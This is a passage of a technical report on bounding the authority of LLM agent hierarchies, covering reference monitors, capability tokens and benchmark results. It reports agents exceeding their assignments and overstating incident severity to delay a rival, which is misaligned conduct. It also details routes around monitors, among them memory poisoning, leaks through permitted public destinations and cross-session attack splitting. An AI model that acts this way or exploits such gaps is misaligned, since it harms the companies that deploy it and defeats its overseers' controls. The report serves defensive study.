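How long a false entry lasts depends on the memory system. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, planted text once in a single agent's input and followed its effects over later tasks. The agent did what the attacker wanted in 9% to 46% of later tasks across five memory systems, with the text tuned to each system. When the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations and the tasks were more varied, the range fell to between 0% and 5%. The text also spread in all five systems, for example when an agent acted on it and then stored a record of its action. Deleting the original entry may therefore leave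 copies behind.

These tests used a single agent, and Baek and colleagues found that most of the published attack experiments they reviewed did too. Shared memory adds another weakness to a hierarchy. If the purchasing company's supervisor and management agent read the same notes, the management agent may check a report against them and find that they agree, even though both contain the same false claim.

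## How bounded authority works

A company can limit the damage from false messages, even if its agents can't recognise them, by deciding in advance what each agent may do and enforcing those limits in ordinary software that no message can override. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) sets a demanding standard for this approach. Even if an attacker controls everything a model writes, the agent should be unable to exceed the authority delegated to it or use a stolen credential outside its own part of the system, and its actions should leave a record that identifies it.

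### Principles from 1975

Bounded authority is much older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), and three of them matter most here.

Under least privilege, each program has only the permissions its job requires. This limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to investigate when someone misuses a permission. The purchasing company breaks this principle because its payment agent can send any sum.

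Complete mediation means that software checks permissions on every attempt to use a resource. It therefore needs a reliable way to tell who made each request, and it can't rely on an old check after permissions change.

Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses any request that no rule allows. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets through something that should have been blocked, perhaps unnoticed.

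Saltzer and Schroeder also warn that the power to change permissions counts as a permission. Whether a user can open a file depends partly on whether that user can change the file's access rules, or change who may change them. In the purchasing company, the payment agent can pay only the account on a supplier's record, but this limit protects the company only if the agent that edits the record is also limited.

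### Capabilities

A system can store permissions in two main ways. It can keep a list for each object of who may use it, or it can give each user capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves the holder may use a particular object. Dennis and Van Horn introduced capabilities in 1966.

Capabilities can solve the problem Hardy described, in which a compiler overwrote a billing file. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) explains that a capability works because it combines the name of a resource with the authority to use it. A customer who wanted debugging output would have given the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would have used that instead of its own permission. No customer had a capability for the billing file, so no customer could have caused the compiler to overwrite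 it this way.

A capability can give access to more than it names, for example if it opens a folder that contains other capabilities. Bhardwaj (2026) proves in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* that, in an environment that enforces capabilities properly, an add-on for an agent can never gain more authority than its declared capabilities provide, directly or through further capabilities. This limit resembles an agent's reach, which also includes everything the agent can get to indirectly.

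### The model proposes and the monitor decides

In an agent system, a reference monitor stands between the models and their tools. When the payment agent's model writes a request to pay $4,200, the scaffolding passes it to the monitor. The monitor allows or refuses the request based on the agent's stored permissions, regardless of the wording around it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, applies complete mediation to tool calls, meaning that a monitor checks every call, including the coordinator's, even if the session began with a broad credential. The review distinguishes two graphs that the monitor needs to consult. One records who passed authority to whom, and the other records where content came from. A tool such as an email inbox appears in both, because an agent needs permission to open it and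 its contents may come from an attacker.

A model can ignore a rule in its prompt, or a later message can override the rule. As Muruaga (2026) notes in *Bounded Agents*, an instruction to ask before deleting is not equivalent to software that refuses to delete without approval.

Limits expressed in words also tend to get lost as agents pass tasks along. *MasDrift* (2026) describes delegation in which the goal is preserved at every handoff, but the user's restriction is weakened, then dropped and finally violated. If the monitor stores the restriction, agents don't have to repeat it at each handoff.

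An agent may exceed its limits even when it knows them. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) examines agents that each receive a written record of the resources assigned to them but have broader technical permissions, so only process, review and convention hold them to the assignment. The paper studies violations that occur without an attacker, when the agent could have succeeded within its assignment. These violations are a good reason to make the permissions match the assignment.

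The company still has to trust the monitor, its signing keys and its log, which Muruaga assumes attackers can't compromise. The design also works only if every action passes through the monitor, and an agent with its own connection to the bank could bypass it. In *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, Sweeney (2026) proposes wrapping credentials so that agents never see them, which would prevent an agent from using the bank's password elsewhere.

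### Narrowing authority at each step

Muruaga's design, the Agentic Principal Chain, follows authority from the person who starts a task (p₀) to the coordinator (p₁) and on to the workers (p₂ and so on). Each has a scope with four parts:

S = (R, A, D, X)

R is the set of resources it may use, A the types of action it may take, D the classes of data it may handle, and X the pairs of action types that may not both occur in one session. Whenever one agent delegates to another, software combines the first agent's scope with a fixed scope for the second agent's role:

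S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ)

The operation ⊓ keeps only what both scopes allow and adds together what they forbid:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The agents take no part in this calculation, so a worker can't gain a wider scope by persuading another agent. Prohibitions can only accumulate, so no agent further down the hierarchy can remove one.

The forbidden pairs address the purchasing company theft, which combines two ordinary tasks. If the company forbids changing a bank account and making a payment in the same session, the monitor blocks whichever comes second. It tracks the whole session, so it detects the pair even though a different worker does each task.

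Muruaga proves that this works if every outcome the company wants to prevent requires at least one pair of action types in X. When an agent proposes the second action of a pair, the first is already in the history, so the monitor refuses and the outcome can't occur. The proof also needs a complete list of pairs that stays fixed during the session. The monitor must check actions one at a time, since otherwise two simultaneous actions by different workers could both pass before either reached the history. For attacks that need three or more steps, the implementation can also forbid ordered sequences.

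The pairs refer only to types of action, so changing Alder's account would also block a payment to Birch, unless the company defined separate types for each supplier. Each session also has its own history, so a change made in one session would not block a payment in the next.

### Why reachable damage does not grow

Scopes limit what an agent can do but not how much. Muruaga therefore adds six budgets for the length of the delegation chain, total damage, irreversible effects, the sensitivity of data, actions that cross domains, and computing cost. Software sets these budgets at the start of a session, and their ceilings can only fall along the chain.

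The damage budget depends on a score between 0 and 1 for each resource, called blast(r). The default formula gives a weight of 40% to how many people or systems the resource affects, 40% to how hard the damage is to reverse, and 20% to how sensitive the data is. In Muruaga's examples, one user's calendar entry scores 0.14 and a production database 0.88. An agent's blast radius is the set of resources it may use and can still afford:

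BR(pᵢ) = R(S(pᵢ)) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ βmax(pᵢ) − βused(pᵢ)}

Here βmax is the agent's ceiling and βused the amount already spent along the chain. The theorem states that the blast radius never grows from one agent to the next:

BR(pᵢ) ⊆ BR(pᵢ₋₁)

A child agent's authority can't exceed its parent's. Narrowing the scope can remove resources but not add any. The remaining budget can't grow, because the ceiling can't rise and the amount spent can't fall, since each agent starts from its parent's total. Any resource within the child's budget is therefore within the parent's too. Both sets in the formula are subsets of the parent's corresponding sets, so their intersection is a subset of the parent's intersection. The same argument applies at every further step.

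The theorem depends on this cumulative accounting. Suppose the coordinator has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used 0.6, which leaves 0.4. It delegates to a worker with a ceiling of 0.7. If the worker's total started at zero, the worker could use a resource that scores 0.5, which would put the coordinator over its own ceiling. If the worker inherits the 0.6 instead, it has only 0.1 left and can't use that resource.

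The theorem allows the blast radius to stay the same at every level, so it does not guarantee that authority shrinks. By default, though, each agent's ceiling is 70% of its parent's, so after three steps it is about 34% of the original.

The theorem also covers only a single chain, but a coordinator usually has several workers. A coordinator with an unspent budget of 1.0 could give three workers 0.7 each, a total of 2.1. Each grant would satisfy the theorem, so the workers would also need to draw on one shared account to keep their total spending within the budget. Surapani and colleagues list "aggregation bounds" among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization.

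Scope and budget form one of six conditions that the monitor checks before every action. If any condition fails, it refuses.

| Condition | For a payment in the purchasing company |
|---|---|
| Identity | The request really comes from the payment agent |
| Scope, combinations and budget | The agent may pay, no forbidden pair would result, and enough budget remains |
| Context | The request belongs to the current task and does not repeat an old one |
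| Approval | If the payment could do serious harm, someone has approved this exact payment |
| Evidence | The log is available to record the payment |
| Intent | The payment fits the purpose declared at the start of the session |

### Grants that a company can take back

DelegateGuard, which Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) present in a paper of the same name, pays closer attention to who holds a permission and where data may go. It stores each permission as a grant with seven fields:

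| Field | Meaning | Example for the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| h | The agent that holds the grant | Payment agent |
| p | Its purpose | March invoices/payments |
| L | Labels of the data it may move | Payment details |
| O | Operations it may carry out | Send |
| S | Sinks, the places it may send data | The company's bank |
| d | How many more levels it may delegate | 0 |
| r | Whether someone has revoked it | No |

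An agent proposes an action with its own name hₐ, a purpose pₐ, an operation oₐ, a sink sₐ and the labels Lₐ of the data involved. The monitor allows it only if

hₐ = h, pₐ ⪯ p, oₐ ∈ O, Lₐ ⊆ L, sₐ ∈ S

and neither this grant nor any grant above it has been revoked. The symbol ⪯ means that the action's purpose is the same as the grant's or a part of it. A payment for a March invoice to the company's bank would pass. The same payment details sent to an outside website would fail, because the website is not in S.

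To delegate, an agent proposes a new grant, and the monitor compares it with the agent's own (parent) grant. The new grant's purpose must fall within the parent's, its labels, operations and sinks must be subsets of the parent's, and its depth d must be smaller. In an example from the paper, a coordinator summarising a contract may read, transform and transmit the contract's text, and may also delegate. It can permit a formatting worker to transform the text and transmit it to the user. If it tries to add an outside website as a sink, the monitor rejects the grant before the worker receives anything.

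These rules guarantee that every action that moves data has an unbroken chain of active grants leading back to the user. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove this by induction. Only trusted software can create the first grant, every later grant must pass the comparison with its parent, and every action must pass the test against its own grant.

Revoking a grant also revokes all the grants below it. This matters because agents often work through queues. If the company cancels a payment run at 10:00 and the payment agent reaches its next task at 10:05, the monitor follows the chain of grants upward, finds the cancelled one and blocks the task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same point about long tasks, where a check at the start would miss a later change of permissions, so the change has to interrupt agents that have already started.

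A component called the trusted adapter turns the user's authorisation into the first grant, using templates in the prototype. Labels come from the software that fetches the data, so an agent can't relabel a confidential contract as public. But the monitor enforces whatever grant the adapter creates, so if the adapter allows too much, the agents below can use the extra authority.

DelegateGuard's attenuation rule compares a child's grant only with its parent's, while Muruaga's rule also applies a limit for the child's role. If a captured coordinator tried to give the invoice reader permission to edit supplier records, DelegateGuard's rule alone would allow it as long as the coordinator held that permission itself. Muruaga's rule would remove the permission, because editing records is not part of an invoice reader's role.

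### Tokens that carry their own limits

A monitor with a central table of grants suits a company that runs all its agents itself. When agents and tools belong to different organisations, each request has to carry its own permissions. A token is a piece of data that holds these permissions, and cryptography prevents its holder from removing the limits on them.

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, describe an efficient design. It relies on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code that nobody can produce without the key. Suppose the payment service has a secret key K:

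1. The service creates a token with a random identifier n and the signature σ₀ = HMAC(K, n).
2. The coordinator adds the condition "supplier is Alder" and calculates σ₁ = HMAC(σ₀, "supplier is Alder"). It gives the payment agent the identifier, the condition and σ₁, but keeps σ₀.
3. The payment agent presents the token. The service recalculates the signatures from K and checks that the payment meets the condition.

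The payment agent could add another condition by using σ₁ as the next key. To remove the first condition, it would need σ₀, which it can't work out from σ₁. A condition can also require fresh proof from another service, such as proof that the finance department has approved the payment.

The main drawbacks of macaroons are that only the service with the key can verify them and that anyone who obtains one can use it within its conditions. Biscuit, a later design that is now an Eclipse Foundation project, solves the first problem with public-key signatures. Anyone with the issuer's public key can verify a token, but issuing a new one requires the private key. Each block of conditions has a signature that also covers the public key for the next block, so changing or removing a block makes the token invalid.

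In OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another, a server usually issues the tokens that grant access. An extension by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), lets a program trade one token for another. The server can issue a token with narrower access and record who is acting for whom, but the standard does not require it to narrow access. The exchange does not tightly link the two tokens, so revoking the old one does not automatically revoke the new one, as it would in DelegateGuard.

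Asking a server at every step takes time and makes the agents depend on it. Niyikiza's draft therefore lets agents derive narrower tokens offline. These tokens can limit a tool's inputs, such as the amount of a payment. An agent must also prove that it holds a matching private key, so a stolen token cannot be used without that key. Niyikiza submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Asor (2026), in *Agent Delegation Chain*, proposes a similar format and intends it to converge with Niyikiza's.

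AgentCap (Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues a token for each approved request. In its sample banking policy, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The recipient must also appear in material the policy trusts, such as the user's request, so a bank account that appears only in a document the agent has read would not qualify. When an agent delegates, the new token keeps the same action and resource, and its lifetime and number of calls cannot increase. The new token must also allow fewer further delegations.

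AgentCap also restricts agents that keep testing its limits. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and every denied request reduces the score by 30%. The software revokes all of an agent's permissions when its score falls below 0.3, which happens after three denials in a row, when the score is 0.274. A compromised coordinator would therefore soon lose its authority if it kept proposing forbidden actions itself. But it could keep rewording a request that a worker's model had refused, because AgentCap does not count such a refusal as a denial unless the company's software reports it.

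| Design | Who can make a narrower token | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Macaroons | Any holder | The service that issued it |
| Biscuit | Any holder | Anyone with the original public key |
| OAuth token exchange | The authorization server | Depends on the type of token |
| Niyikiza's tokens | Any holder, up to a set depth | Any checkpoint with the issuer's public key |
| AgentCap | A holder, where the policy allows it for both types of agent | The gateway in front of the tools |

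### A payment with two limits

Suppose the purchasing company limits the payment agent to $10,000 per payment and the coordinator to $2,000. When the coordinator delegates a payment, software works out what the payment agent may do on that task.

| | Coordinator | Payment agent's role | Payment agent on this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Alder and Birch | All | Alder and Birch |
| Actions | Read invoices, change records, pay | Pay | Pay |
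| Largest payment | $2,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Forbidden in one session | Changing an account and paying | Raising a limit and paying | Both combinations |

The payment agent may pay up to $2,000, the smaller of the two limits. (Muruaga's scope has no field for amounts, but Niyikiza's tokens can express them, and the narrowing works the same way.) Without this rule, the coordinator could get around its own limit by asking the payment agent for $10,000, making the payment agent a confused deputy. Because of the role's limit, even a coordinator with a limit of $50,000 could get no more than $10,000 from the payment agent at a time.

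A limit on each payment does not limit the total. Five payments of $2,000 would move $10,000, so the company also needs a running total, which all its payment agents would have to share.

The limits also block the $4,200 invoice that the company paid on an ordinary day. The payment agent's role allows the payment, but the coordinator's limit does not. To pay it, the company has to raise the coordinator's limit to at least $4,200, and anyone who takes over the coordinator gains the higher limit.

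### The coordinator keeps the widest reach

This is a general consequence of attenuation. The argument here is original analysis, although it follows directly from the rules. If a worker can never have more authority than the coordinator that delegates to it, the coordinator must have everything that any of its workers needs:

A(w₁) ∪ A(w₂) ∪ … ⊆ A(c)

Here c is the coordinator and the w's are its workers. Muruaga's theorem limits the damage from a captured worker and keeps a captured coordinator within the authority the user granted. But a captured coordinator could still do more damage than any other agent in the hierarchy.

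In the published designs, an agent that can delegate a permission also holds that permission itself. In DelegateGuard's contract example, the coordinator holds every operation that the formatting worker receives. In AgentCap, a worker's token keeps the action and resource from the supervisor's token, so the supervisor must have had permission for that action. Niyikiza's draft has no separate tokens for delegating and acting, so a coordinator with a token for payments can use it to pay. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise lets a program use the same key to access a resource or to delegate that access.

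Strict attenuation could therefore make the purchasing company's coordinator more powerful. In the basic version, it could neither pay a supplier nor change a bank account. Now it needs authority to do both. This doesn't add to what it can bring about, because the workers already did whatever it asked, but an attacker who captures it may now be able to act directly and bypass a worker that would have refused a suspicious request.

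### Reducing the coordinator's reach

The company has several ways to reduce what an attacker gains by capturing the coordinator. The mechanisms come from the works above, but the comparison is this report's own and uses the theft through a changed bank account as its test case.

| Remedy | Can a captured coordinator still complete the theft? |
|---|---|
| Narrow grants for each task | Only if one task allows both steps, or it can combine two tasks |
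| Authority issued directly to workers | Only if the issuer accepts the false account |
| Requests without authority to act | Yes, if the workers obey |
| Separation of duties | Only if it also controls or deceives the second party |

A narrow grant could replace the coordinator's standing permission to pay suppliers with permission to pay Alder up to $4,200, once, within ten minutes. An attacker would then gain little unless Alder's record already contained a false account. But something other than the coordinator has to define each task. Templates may work for invoices, which are much alike, but they work less well for tasks that depend on information the agents find along the way. Mallick and colleagues consider such tasks common. An adapter that must allow for every possible need will create a broad grant. Some legitimate tasks, such as adding a supplier and paying its first invoice,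 also require both steps of the theft.

Authority can also be issued directly to workers. For example, the company's finance system could match an invoice with an order and a delivery, then give the payment agent permission to pay it. The coordinator would never hold that permission, which would therefore be an exception to the rule that a parent must have everything its child has. Even if the permission passed through the coordinator, a system like DelegateGuard would not let the coordinator use it, because each grant names its holder. However, the finance system has to check the invoice, order and delivery itself. If it issues permission whenever the coordinator reports an approved invoice, an attacker who controls the coordinator can get a payment authorized by reporting a false approval, making the finance system another confused deputy.

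**Requests without authority to act.** The basic purchasing company already works this way, since its coordinator can request payments but not make them. Suresh and Gao express the idea as "communication does not imply authority": agents may exchange information, but each acts only within its own permissions. A worker can still become a confused deputy, however. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also describes a variant in which an agent that lacks a permission creates a new agent to do the forbidden work.

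This remedy conflicts with the narrowing rule. Under that rule, a coordinator with no authority to pay could never get an invoice paid, because the payment agent would also have no authority to pay while working for it. Without the rule, the payment agent uses its own authority because the coordinator asks it to. The company can avoid both problems if the authority for the payment comes from elsewhere, such as the finance system's permission to pay one approved invoice. The coordinator could then decide when to request the payment, but not how much to pay or to whom.

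**Separation of duties.** Saltzer and Schroeder recommend mechanisms that need two keys, like a bank's safe-deposit box, so that no single deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat them. The purchasing company could require the finance department to confirm every new bank account with the supplier before any payment goes to it. A macaroon can enforce this rule by requiring proof from the finance department's own service. Muruaga's design can require a single-use approval tied to the exact details of an action.

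The two keys must be independent. If the record editor and the payment agent both obey the coordinator, an attacker who captures the coordinator has both keys, even though they are separate agents. The finance department would also have to contact the supplier using details it already had, since a phone number from the coordinator might belong to the attacker. Confirmation takes time, so a company would probably reserve it for new bank accounts and large payments. Muruaga's design similarly requires approval only when an action's potential harm exceeds a threshold.

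## What limits on authority prevent and what they leave open

A test can overstate how well limits on authority work, because an attack also fails when the model ignores the text an attacker planted in a document. Muruaga therefore had the test software insert the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the model had obeyed. The tasks and attackers' goals came from AgentDojo, a public benchmark that covers office work, banking, travel and workplace chat. Muruaga tested 609 pairs of task and attack with and without the Agentic Principal Chain, the design that narrows authority at each delegation and forbids certain pairs of actions.

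| Attack | Success without limits | Success with limits |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of data or money | 75% to 100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| Destruction, such as deleting files | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, such as adding calendar events | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Some attacks failed even without limits because they depended on conditions that one inserted call did not meet.

Theft usually takes two steps, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing it, so a policy that forbids that pair of actions can stop it. Destruction and manipulation often take only one step, which the monitor could only compare with the purpose declared at the start of the session. In 14 of the 18 attacks that got through, the attacker's action was the same type as the user's task, such as a calendar change during a task that allowed calendar changes. In the other four, the agent deleted a file after reading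 one, which the policy did not forbid.

On InjecAgent, another benchmark, the monitor blocked all 544 attempts to steal data when its list of forbidden pairs was complete, but 39.9% of the attempts succeeded when one pair was missing from the list.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) measured the effect of credential limits separately from the model's behavior. Five small open models worked through 128 scenarios containing planted instructions. The software recorded each model's next request, then replayed the identical request under a broad credential and under three narrow ones. The models requested something outside the task 2,054 times. Of these requests, 1,649 did harm under the broad credential and none did under the narrow ones. The narrow credentials also refused no legitimate request, but the researcher had written them by hand for tasks known in advance.

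Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap, which issues a short-lived token for each approved request, with live models that could themselves resist attacks. On AgentDojo, it cut the attack success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, the rates fell from 23.2% to 8.6% and from 12.0% to zero, respectively. The attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o either needed only a misleading answer, which no check on tools can stop, or used inputs that the policy had left unprotected or unlabelled. Suresh and Gao set their policies before the runs, so the same gaps were presumably there for GPT-5.4, and its zeros may partly reflect that it never attempted the actions those gaps allowed.

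### Authority that no attack has used yet

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured such gaps by checking whether defences would allow tool calls that no agent had made. In one AgentDojo task, a landlord announces a higher rent and the user asks the agent to adjust the standing payment, which requires changing the amount of payment 7. An attack planted in the landlord's notice tries to redirect payment 6 to the attacker's account. Both calls use the same tool, so a rule that only lists permitted tools has to allow both or neither.

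The researchers built 10,471 test calls from 97 tasks and gave harmful calls more weight. A list of permitted tools left 36% of the unneeded authority open and would have allowed 99 of 609 attacks. Rules that also fixed every input left 0.2% open and would have allowed one attack. Five existing defences left 8% to 30% open in their standard configurations. Four of them would have allowed between 16 and 46 of the 609 attacks, and the fifth, Claude Code's Auto mode, would have allowed 74 of 581.

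Sharma and colleagues did not test the Agentic Principal Chain, DelegateGuard or AgentCap. But Muruaga's monitor also checks the type of each action rather than its inputs, and two of the attacks that got past it changed scheduled payments during tasks that allowed such changes. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends evaluating both what agents do and which unauthorised effects remain possible.

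### Chains of agents

In these benchmarks, one agent holds all the tools. There is less evidence on hierarchies. Muruaga ran 99 scenarios in which authority passed through two to eight delegations, with attacks such as widening a scope or overspending a budget. The monitor allowed 23 and refused 76, as expected in every case. AgentCap refused all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

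Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard on 45 attacks across five kinds of office work. In each attack, planted text reached a worker through a tool, shared memory or another agent. The text told the worker to send data outside, give another agent wider authority, or carry on after the user had cancelled the task. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44, and DelegateGuard blocked all of these actions.

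These perfect scores show that the software follows its rules. Every attack on DelegateGuard involved a request that the grant plainly excluded, so any correct implementation would have blocked it. The two small models' behaviour is more informative, because it shows how little they resisted.

Muruaga's threat model assumes that the attacker controls one agent. Muruaga argues that even if the attacker controls two or more, the blast radius can't grow along a chain and forbidden pairs still apply within each session. The remaining danger is coordination between sessions. This follows from the rules, but Muruaga reports no experiment that tests it.

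Even one captured agent can exploit the gap between sessions. The monitor blocked 23 of a separate set of 24 attack variants that Muruaga designed. The remaining variant read confidential data in one session and sent it out in another. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey and Jain, 2026) found a similar weakness in language models used as judges. Nine models almost always approved such actions when shown each run separately, but flagged the violation when shown two runs together. To enforce rules that can be broken across runs, a monitor has to compare runs or accept false alarms. The purchasing company could require every session to check the date of a supplier's last account change, which would connect the two halves of the theft.

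### A permitted destination that outsiders can see

DelegateGuard did less well in a longer test, in which agents running on Qwen2.5-7B exchanged messages and could revise a plan after a refusal. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in 9 of 45 with it. The agents completed all 45 tasks in the runs without an attack.

All nine leaks came from code review, where the worker's job was to describe a security flaw in a comment that outsiders could read. The worker included secret details of the flaw, and the monitor allowed this because the grant covered that worker, that kind of data and that destination.

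Tran-Truong and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that this problem affects every monitor that ignores the content and amount of the data. If an active grant permits a destination that outsiders can observe, some sequence of actions that the monitor approves will carry any chosen secret through that destination.

The proof is short. Suppose the monitor's decision is

D(h, p, o, L, s)

where h is the agent, p the purpose, o the operation, L the data labels and s the destination, and the chain of grants is active. The monitor allows a harmless message with these values. Now replace the text with a secret and keep all five values the same. The monitor receives the same inputs, so it gives the same answer, and an outsider reads the secret at s.

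Keeping L the same is an important step. If reliable software labelled every secret, and no grant let that label reach a public destination, the replacement would change L and the monitor would refuse it. But in code review, the worker needed permission to write about the flaw. The tests also let workers omit labels, which the intended design would prevent.

The purchasing company has such a destination too. Each payment carries a reference that the supplier can read, so a captured payment agent could put Alder's prices in the reference on a payment to Birch. A monitor could allow only an invoice number in that field, but it would then be checking content, so the proposition would no longer apply.

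DelegateGuard was no better at stopping these leaks than a simple list of permitted destinations. In a set of 26 attacks, both allowed leaks in the same three. DelegateGuard did better in ten other cases, where a worker acted after cancellation or sent the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination. It refused all ten, while the list allowed them all.

### Harm within the rules

In InjecAgent's other 510 cases, the attacker wanted to cause direct harm, and 60.4% of these attacks still succeeded against Muruaga's monitor. Each needed a single action that the agent was allowed to take, but with harmful details. Similarly, a captured payment agent could pay Alder's invoice twice without exceeding its limit on either payment.

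Sometimes a monitor lacks the fact that would reveal the harm. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, describe valid, user-approved actions that break an organisation's rules because of facts the agent can't see. If an employee had already paid Alder's invoice by hand, nothing in the agents' session would show that paying it again was wrong.

False reports are even harder to limit, because sending reports is part of an agent's job. *Permitted but Unauthorized* includes an experiment on this with no attacker. Two agents each had a security incident to resolve and competed for one shared slot, which went to the more severe incident. An agent could delay its rival by changing the rival's incident, which was outside its assignment, or by overstating the severity of its own incident.

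Without enforcement, the rival missed an avoidable deadline in 15 of 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 of 40 with DeepSeek V3.2. A monitor that blocked changes to the rival's incident reduced both figures to zero. But agents still overstated the severity of their own incidents in a few runs. In one run, where a language model did the checking instead of the monitor, the overstatement made the rival miss its deadline.

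False reports did little damage here, partly because the schedule left enough time for both incidents. An attacker would have more reason to use any route that remained open. For example, the supervisor that moved $80,000 to Birch needed only its ordinary permission to send reports.

### The cost in completed tasks

Limits also block legitimate work. The table shows how much task success fell on AgentDojo. The last five rows come from Sharma and colleagues, and the ranges in those rows cover two models that wrote or applied the rules.

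| Defence | Loss of task success (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Agentic Principal Chain, no approvals available | 13.9 |
| Agentic Principal Chain, with simulated human approval | 8.6 |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 | 3.1 and 7.2 |
| Progent | 0 to 5.2 |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 3.4 |
| CaMeL | 4.1 to 21.6 |
| Permission Assistant | 11.3 to 15.5 |
| AC4A | 35.1 to 46.4 |

The studies used different agents, and Muruaga measured task success with attacks present, so small differences between rows mean little. The figure of 8.6 doesn't include the time people would spend on approvals. Muruaga's banking tasks are the closest match for the purchasing company. Success on those tasks fell from 68.8% to 58.8% with approvals and to 50.0% without approvals.

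One defence can prevent agents from completing more tasks than another does without removing more unneeded authority. When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the rules, Progent and AC4A left nearly the same share of unneeded authority open, 10.3% and 11.1% respectively, but agents completed 88% of tasks under Progent and 51% under AC4A.

The quality of the rules seems to matter a great deal. Progent did not lower scores in that test, but it lowered them by about 13 points when Suresh and Gao used GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the rules.

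### Whether the single point has only moved

All these designs depend on components outside the agents. Muruaga's design requires trust in the service that identifies agents, the software that makes and enforces decisions, the signed policy, the approval service and the log. Suresh and Gao's design requires trust in the policy engine, the software around the tools and the cryptographic keys. DelegateGuard needs correct labels and a correct first grant.

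A sceptic could object that limits on authority only move the single point of compromise. Anyone who holds the signing key can issue any permission the tools will accept, and whoever writes the first grant decides what the whole hierarchy may do. Under the earlier definition, both have at least as much reach as the coordinator had.

Tran-Truong and colleagues reply that they have replaced trust in a language model with a smaller problem that people can audit. This is convincing for the monitor itself. DelegateGuard's monitor compares a few fields in one or two microseconds, and it always gives the same answer to the same request under the same grants, regardless of the text in an invoice. Muruaga's implementation has about 2,500 lines of code, few enough for a person to review.

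*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) proves properties of its monitor's core in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The proofs assume that the software around the core translates requests correctly and that the company's labels, approvals and address directory are right. If an attacker changes the directory, the monitor will apply its rule correctly and still send a report to the wrong address.

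Changing even a short policy can have unexpected effects. In an example from *Agenra*, an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the monitor uses the first listed permission that fits. Someone then widens the first permission, for B, to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission. It can then no longer delete B, which the original policy allowed, but it can delete A a second time, which the original policy forbade. Lean checks can catch some of these problems. In a set of 51 policy changes, they approved all 21 that kept existing tasks working and none of the 30 that broke one.

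The component that writes the first grant is a weaker part of the defense. Tran-Truong and colleagues left the monitor unchanged, introduced errors into grants and labels, and reran their 45 attacks and 45 legitimate actions.

| Mistake | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One extra outside destination | 30 | 0 |
| Extra outside destination and missing labels | 30 | 0 |
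| Purpose set too broadly | 0 | 45 |
| Wrong label that the grant did not cover | 0 | 45 |
| Missing permission to send | 0 | 45 |
| Any of five other mistakes, such as an unused operation | 0 | 0 |

Allowing one extra permitted destination let through every attack except the 15 that relied on a cancelled task. It also blocked no legitimate work, so users would have had no reason to complain. The mistakes that stopped all work were safe and easy to notice. The five mistakes that were harmless against these attacks might not be against others. Extra labels, for example, could matter if a permitted destination were public.

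The experiment therefore supports only part of the reply. A first grant is short enough for a person to read, but this protects the company only if someone reads it before the agents start. DelegateGuard's design requires a person or a company rule to confirm every new outside destination, which addresses the most damaging mistake in the table.

People can review grants by hand if there are only a few templates, but a company with many kinds of task may want a language model to write the grants. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, had a model translate 372 written access rules into code. With a single prompt, 15.3% of the results were correct. Splitting the work into steps with automatic checks raised this to 50.3%. Their standard also covered coding style, so some of the failures were probably harmless. But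 with the single prompt, the model got 62.5% of prohibitions wrong, sometimes writing code that prohibited nothing, and it still got 12.5% wrong with the stepwise method.

A model that writes an agent's permissions may also read text from outsiders. Progent updates its rules as tool results arrive. These updates made the rules stricter in tests by Sharma and colleagues, but they also mean that planted text could influence the rules. According to Muruaga, a newer version of Progent automatically applies only changes that narrow the agent's authority and requires approval for any that widen it.

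Attackers can also target the software that enforces these limits. *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reported flaws in LiteLLM, which many companies use to connect applications to model providers. LiteLLM does a different job from a monitor between agents and tools, but a company that sends every agent action through one program faces a similar risk.

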